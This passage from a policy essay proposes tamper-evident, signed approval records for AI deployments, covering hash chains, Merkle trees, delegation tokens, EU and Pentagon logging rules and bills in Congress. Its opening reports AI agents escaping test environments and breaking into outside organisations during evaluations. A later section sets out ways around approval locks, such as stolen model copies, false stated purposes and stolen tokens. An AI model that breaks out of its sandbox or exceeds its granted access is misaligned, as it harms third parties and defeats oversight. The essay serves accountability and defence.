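Those decisions seem to have mattered, judging by OpenAI's own figures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, and some had budgets far larger than customers could use. In experiments after the attack, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its public products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI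 says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of events. This is a fair defence of the people who designed the test, since the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about, and a test of maximum ability has to run without some safeguards. It is a weaker defence of the decisions made after 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

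Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The word "misconfigured" suggests human error more directly than "the agent did it", because someone had to choose the settings or fail to check them. But it does not identify that person, or whoever decided that the test was ready to run.

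The delay of up to three months also matters, because staff forget and companies delete logs. In the Australian case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, the access happened in June 2026, the government learned of it in September and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. A log kept for only 60 days would have been deleted before the government knew to ask for it. A separate record of who approved the system's use would take up almost no space, even if kept for years.

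## Making approval records complete and hard to alter

Whoever keeps an approval record can usually change it. Poindexter had to tear up a piece of paper, but an official who controls a database can alter a name or a date and leave no visible trace. Engineers know how to build a log that lets readers detect such changes. Making sure every approval is logged is harder, because it means locking the AI system until someone has signed for its use.

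### A chain of hashes

A tamper-evident log relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a record of any length into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two records that share a hash.

The log links its entries by calculating each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

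h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function, record_i is entry number i, and h_(i-1) is the hash of the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from h_0 = 0.

In a toy version, suppose three approvals let a unit watch 20, 60 and 15 people. Let H multiply each record by 37, add 11 times the previous hash and keep the last three digits. The first hash is 37 × 20 = 740. The second calculation gives 37 × 60 + 11 × 740 = 10,360, so the hash is 360. The third gives 37 × 15 + 11 × 360 = 4,515, so the hash is 515. Later, an official changes the 60 to 90 to hide that the unit watched 30 people without approval.

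| Entry | People covered | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 740 | 740 |
| 2 | 60, changed to 90 | 360 | 470 |
| 3 | 15 | 515 | 725 |

If the official changes only the number, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 470, but the log has 360. If the official corrects that hash as well, the third one no longer matches. The official could make the log consistent again by recalculating every hash to the end, but the final hash would then be 725 instead of 515. Anyone outside the unit who had noted the original final hash would know that someone had changed an earlier entry.

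The protection therefore depends on an outsider holding a recent final hash. Without one, whoever controls the log can rewrite all of it or cut off the latest entries. The toy function would also be easy to cheat because it has only 1,000 possible results, while SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77. An agency could publish its final SHA-256 hash every day, even for a classified log, because nobody can work back from the hash to the approvals.

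### Proving that one entry belongs to a million

To check an early entry against the final hash of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later hash. A Merkle tree makes this check much quicker. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. Eight entries take three rounds of pairing, because eight hashes become four, then two, then one. A million entries take 20 rounds, because 2^20 is just over a million.

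To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the log's keeper supplies one neighbouring hash for each round. For the third of eight entries, these are the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines the hash of entry 3 with each of these in turn, and the result should match the published root. For a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, which total 640 bytes with SHA-256.

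A judge could use such a proof to check the approval for watching the pharmacist without seeing anyone else's. The keeper should add a random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a neighbouring record, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

### Signatures and approval by several people

Hashes show whether a record has changed, and a digital signature shows whose key was used to approve it. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the record's hash to produce a number, which is the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can practically produce it without the private key. If someone changes the record, the signature no longer matches it.

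The Hugging Face attack showed that a valid signature does not prove authority, so the software also needs a list of who may approve what. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an AI agent's authority against the same organisational record that governs human delegates. The record has numbered versions, so an investigator could look up who held a power on the day of an approval, even if that person has since left.

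For the riskiest uses, the system can require signatures from k of n people. If three of five must sign, a rogue official has to obtain two more signatures, two people can be on leave without stopping the work, and any three can block it by refusing. Forethought includes approval by several parties among the rules that could make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on a government's domestic opponents. Requiring several approvers would restore some of the chances for people to refuse that automation removes.

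Some methods merge the k signatures into one that does not reveal who signed, so separate signatures are better for tracing responsibility. Even with separate signatures, each signatory may assume that the others checked the details, which recreates the problem of many hands. It would help to make each signatory responsible for a different question, with one signing for the legal basis, another for the test results and a third for the need for the deployment.

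### Approvals that never enter the log

The main limit of a tamper-evident log is that it can expose a changed entry but not one that was never made. If a minister approves a deployment by phone and nobody writes it down, every hash in the log will still be correct. The log also can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded, so Robodebt's misleading Cabinet proposal would have passed all these checks.

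The remedy is to make the system unusable without a signed approval. The law on covert action similarly bars agencies from spending money until the president has issued a written finding. The server that runs an AI model could be set up not to start until it has received a valid approval and logged it. The software that allots computing power in a data centre could apply the same rule to training runs. The Chrome and Safari browsers already reject most website security certificates that lack signed receipts from public tamper-evident logs, which gives companies that issue certificates a strong reason to use the logs.

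*AgentCap* (2026) describes a check on each action an AI agent takes. The agent presents a signed token that specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the declared intent, the expiry time, the number of calls allowed and a reference to an audit record. A gateway then checks that the signature is valid, that the token has not expired or been revoked, that calls remain and that the agent and its request match the token.

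An agent can pass its authority to another agent only for the same action and resource, with no more calls, no later expiry and fewer further handovers. Suppose an agent may read a database ten times before 6 p.m. and allow two further handovers. It can give a second agent at most ten reads before 6 p.m. and at most one further handover. The chain must end because the number of handovers falls each time. But these conditions alone would let the first agent give ten reads to each of five others. *Provable Authority* addresses this by reserving each call against a shared total before the action goes ahead.

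In *AgentCap*, software signs the token that shows the rules allowed an action, so an investigator would still have to find out who set the rules.

### Linking an agent's actions to a named person

Researchers working on authenticated delegation are trying to close this gap. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as instructing an AI system in a way that lets outsiders verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for specific actions.

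Their design uses three tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set limits and an expiry time. The design builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* likewise recommends tokens that carry separate identities for the user and the agent, so that a service can tell an agent's actions from its user's.

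Setting the limits is difficult because people give instructions in ordinary language, which is too vague for software to enforce reliably. South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the instructions into exact rules, such as which folders the agent may open, and that the user correct and approve them. They leave testing the reliability of this translation to future work. The signed rules would be useful evidence of what the user allowed, if the user read them.

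Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built and tested a similar scheme. The person or system that starts a task signs the first block of a token. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed block stating the purpose and any narrower limits, and the last agent can add the result. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Because either a person or a system can sign the first block, an organisation that wants a named approver would have to require a person's signature there.

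These safeguards are far from standard. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined four widely used tools for building and connecting agents and found that three had no built-in way to confine an agent to its delegated authority. The fourth, the Model Context Protocol, offered partial protection. Only one of the four assessments involved running the software; the others relied on reading code or specifications.

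Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that checks every request an agent makes and records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. The broker accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked agent could take all of them without the broker and an average of 1.5 with it. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

These results show that the checks can be fast, but they are weaker evidence that the checks are secure. The researchers tested their own designs against attacks they had chosen. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such protection, and they have not released the broker for others to test. None of the experiments tested whether a government or company could use the records to establish who had approved a harmful deployment.

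### Ways around the lock

An official can avoid the lock by running another copy of the model. A developer can guard its own servers, but its lock has no effect on a stolen copy or on an openly published model that an agency runs on its own machines. Controls on computing power would catch some of these cases, especially large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but would catch far fewer cases in which someone runs a finished model on a handful.

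An approval with a valid signature can also state a false purpose. An intelligence unit could request approval for translation and then rank suspects, and the software may detect only that a permitted user is sending text. Restricting access to data would help. Approval for translation could give the unit access to the intercepted messages but not to the travel records it needs for its ranking.

When people share credentials, the log can't reliably show who approved a use. One attack did succeed against Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, as they had expected. An attacker who could present another agent's identity could use that agent's stolen token. Similarly, if six analysts use one login, or an assistant holds the director's signing key, the log will show a valid signature from someone who may have known nothing about the use.

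A blanket approval passes every check because it covers the action. Software can limit the damage by refusing any approval that lacks an expiry date, a maximum number of uses or a list of permitted data. But a busy organisation will be tempted to make those limits loose.

When an AI agent has several overlapping approvals, the log should show which approval each action relied on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, in which an agent shared by several parties stays available as long as one independent approval remains valid. One official can therefore withdraw approval without disrupting everyone's work, but that official could wrongly believe that the agent had stopped.

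To find uses that bypassed the lock, an auditor has to start from evidence of use, such as a supplier's bill, a data centre's electricity consumption or another organisation's system log, and look for the matching approval. Starting from the approvals can reveal bad ones, but never a use that nobody approved.

### European logging duties

The EU AI Act requires some of these records for the high-risk systems it covers. Article 12, as adopted in 2024, requires such systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

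Most of these logs do not have to identify an approver. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, the log must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 26 also requires police to obtain authorisation before, or within 48 hours of, using such a system on recorded footage to search for a suspect. The authorisation must come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. Police do not need it for the first identification of a potential suspect. They must document each use in the case file, and this documentation is the Act's closest equivalent to an authorisation record.

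None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, including those used in policing and employment, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

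Older systems may remain outside the rules for longer. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply even without a redesign, but the 2024 text gave them until August 2030.

Six months is also a short time in which to trace responsibility. The officers in the opening example followed the pharmacist for five months before they discovered the error. If her ranking dated from just before the surveillance began, she would have about a month to learn of the mistake and ask for the log. The approval record contains less personal data than the system log, so a law could require agencies to keep it for years after the log is deleted.

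### The Pentagon's software rule

The Pentagon, which the administration prefers to call the Department of War (DoW), requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and datasets they use. This rule is narrower than the European duties but already applies. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August 2026. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) includes this record in a package of evidence about the software, alongside a list of its components.

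A person must review and approve AI-generated changes that affect security or safety. The AI provisions do not require the record to name that person, though ordinary software tools often store the account that approved a change. The provisions make developers and their teams "fully accountable" for AI-generated code. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to suggest that staff could be held responsible if the code fails. When a whole team is accountable, naming the reviewer in the record would make it easier to tell who missed a fault.

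The rule excludes software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Parts of the department can also request an exception through an online portal, which should at least leave a record of who asked. Designated officials must be able to audit and monitor the use of approved AI tools.

If software written with AI sends a drone to the wrong place, investigators could learn from the software's record which model helped write it. They would need a different record to learn who approved the drone's mission. Adding a field for the approving official would make the software record more useful, with almost no extra work.

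### Federal records and bills in Congress

Forethought proposes making logs of government AI use federal records. This would go further than the National Archives guidance, which treats a routine log as a record only in some circumstances. Forethought also wants software to flag suspicious AI behaviour automatically to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Automatic flags would reduce an agency's ability to withhold its own log. But unless the law also required agencies to record the approver's name, an agency could keep a complete system log with no authorisation record.

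The HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June 2026, would require the Pentagon to keep records of how it made decisions and selected targets, so that others could review them after a strike, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The bill would also require a designated commander to keep ultimate authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. Including semi-autonomous weapons matters because Directive 3000.09 exempts many of them from senior review.

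A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. Another, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without a person's authorisation. A rule that a person must authorise a strike is easier to enforce if that person also has to sign a record.

All three sponsors are Democrats, and Republicans control the Senate, so the bills have little chance on their own. The annual defence bill is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version that keeps people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

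The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. It would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would help investigators after a failure but would not by itself record who had approved the system. The Senate had failed to begin debate on its own bill a week earlier, and it is unclear which of these provisions, if any, will become law.

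### Cost and delay

Approval records take up very little storage. At 2 kilobytes each, 1,000 approvals a day would add up to about 730 megabytes a year. The larger burden is staff time. If each approval took two minutes, 1,000 of them would take over 33 hours of work a day. An organisation should therefore reserve individual approval for uses that could do serious harm, and cover routine ones with narrow approvals that expire.

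Delay is the military's strongest objection. The software checks are almost instantaneous, but a base under drone attack cannot wait for three officials to sign with their keys. Commanders could approve defensive systems in advance, within set limits, and an emergency override could let someone act first and sign within 48 hours. Anyone using the override should have to give their name at the time, and every use should go to a reviewer. If staff start using it every week, the normal procedure is probably too slow.

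Congress is also under pressure to speed up AI adoption. The version of the defence bill that a House committee approved in June would create a framework for faster security approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Forethought acknowledges that some of its own proposals may slow adoption, which it considers a serious drawback because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

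### Secrecy and privacy

A complete log of sensitive deployments would be a valuable target for spies. Encrypting each entry before copying it to a custodian outside the agency would reduce this risk. The custodian could prove that the entry existed on a certain date and had not changed since, but could not read it.

The decryption key could be split among three bodies, such as an inspector general, a court and a congressional committee, so that any two would have to cooperate to open an entry. President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general shows why one custodian would not be enough. But if two of the bodies refused to cooperate or lost their parts of the key, nobody could read the entry.

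The government could release the contents of approval records in stages, publishing the number of approvals each year, the offices responsible after a few years, and the names once those people were no longer in danger. Delayed release does little for someone an agency is watching now, but approvers would know that their decisions will not stay secret forever.

Privacy can conflict with permanent records. The Home Office deletes the personal data behind a face-recognition alert within 24 hours. A log can allow such deletions without breaking its hash chain if it keeps each entry's hash in the chain and stores the personal data separately. Staff can then delete the data and the random number added to it, and auditors can still verify the rest of the log. South and colleagues also describe credentials that reveal only the facts a particular check requires. For example, an outside service could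 learn that an agent had a valid approval without learning everything about the person who gave it.

### Signing without thought

Requiring more signatures can lead people to consider each request less carefully. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users who face constant requests grant permission without reading them. If the officer who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets had signed every approval digitally, the record would have been complete despite the brief reviews.

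Sampling can expose careless approvals. Each month, an independent reviewer could choose 60 approvals at random and ask the signatories what they had checked. If 5% of approvals were recognisably careless, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If only 1% were, it would fall to about 45%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal widespread carelessness but could easily miss a single disastrous approval, so the reviewer should examine every approval in the most dangerous category.

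The agency should publish the log's root hash before the reviewer draws the sample, so that nobody can alter the chosen entries afterwards without detection. Reviewers could also test signatories by planting false requests that a careful signatory would refuse, much as airports test X-ray screeners by inserting fake images of weapons. In a targeting system, engineers would first have to make sure that a planted request could never lead to a real strike.
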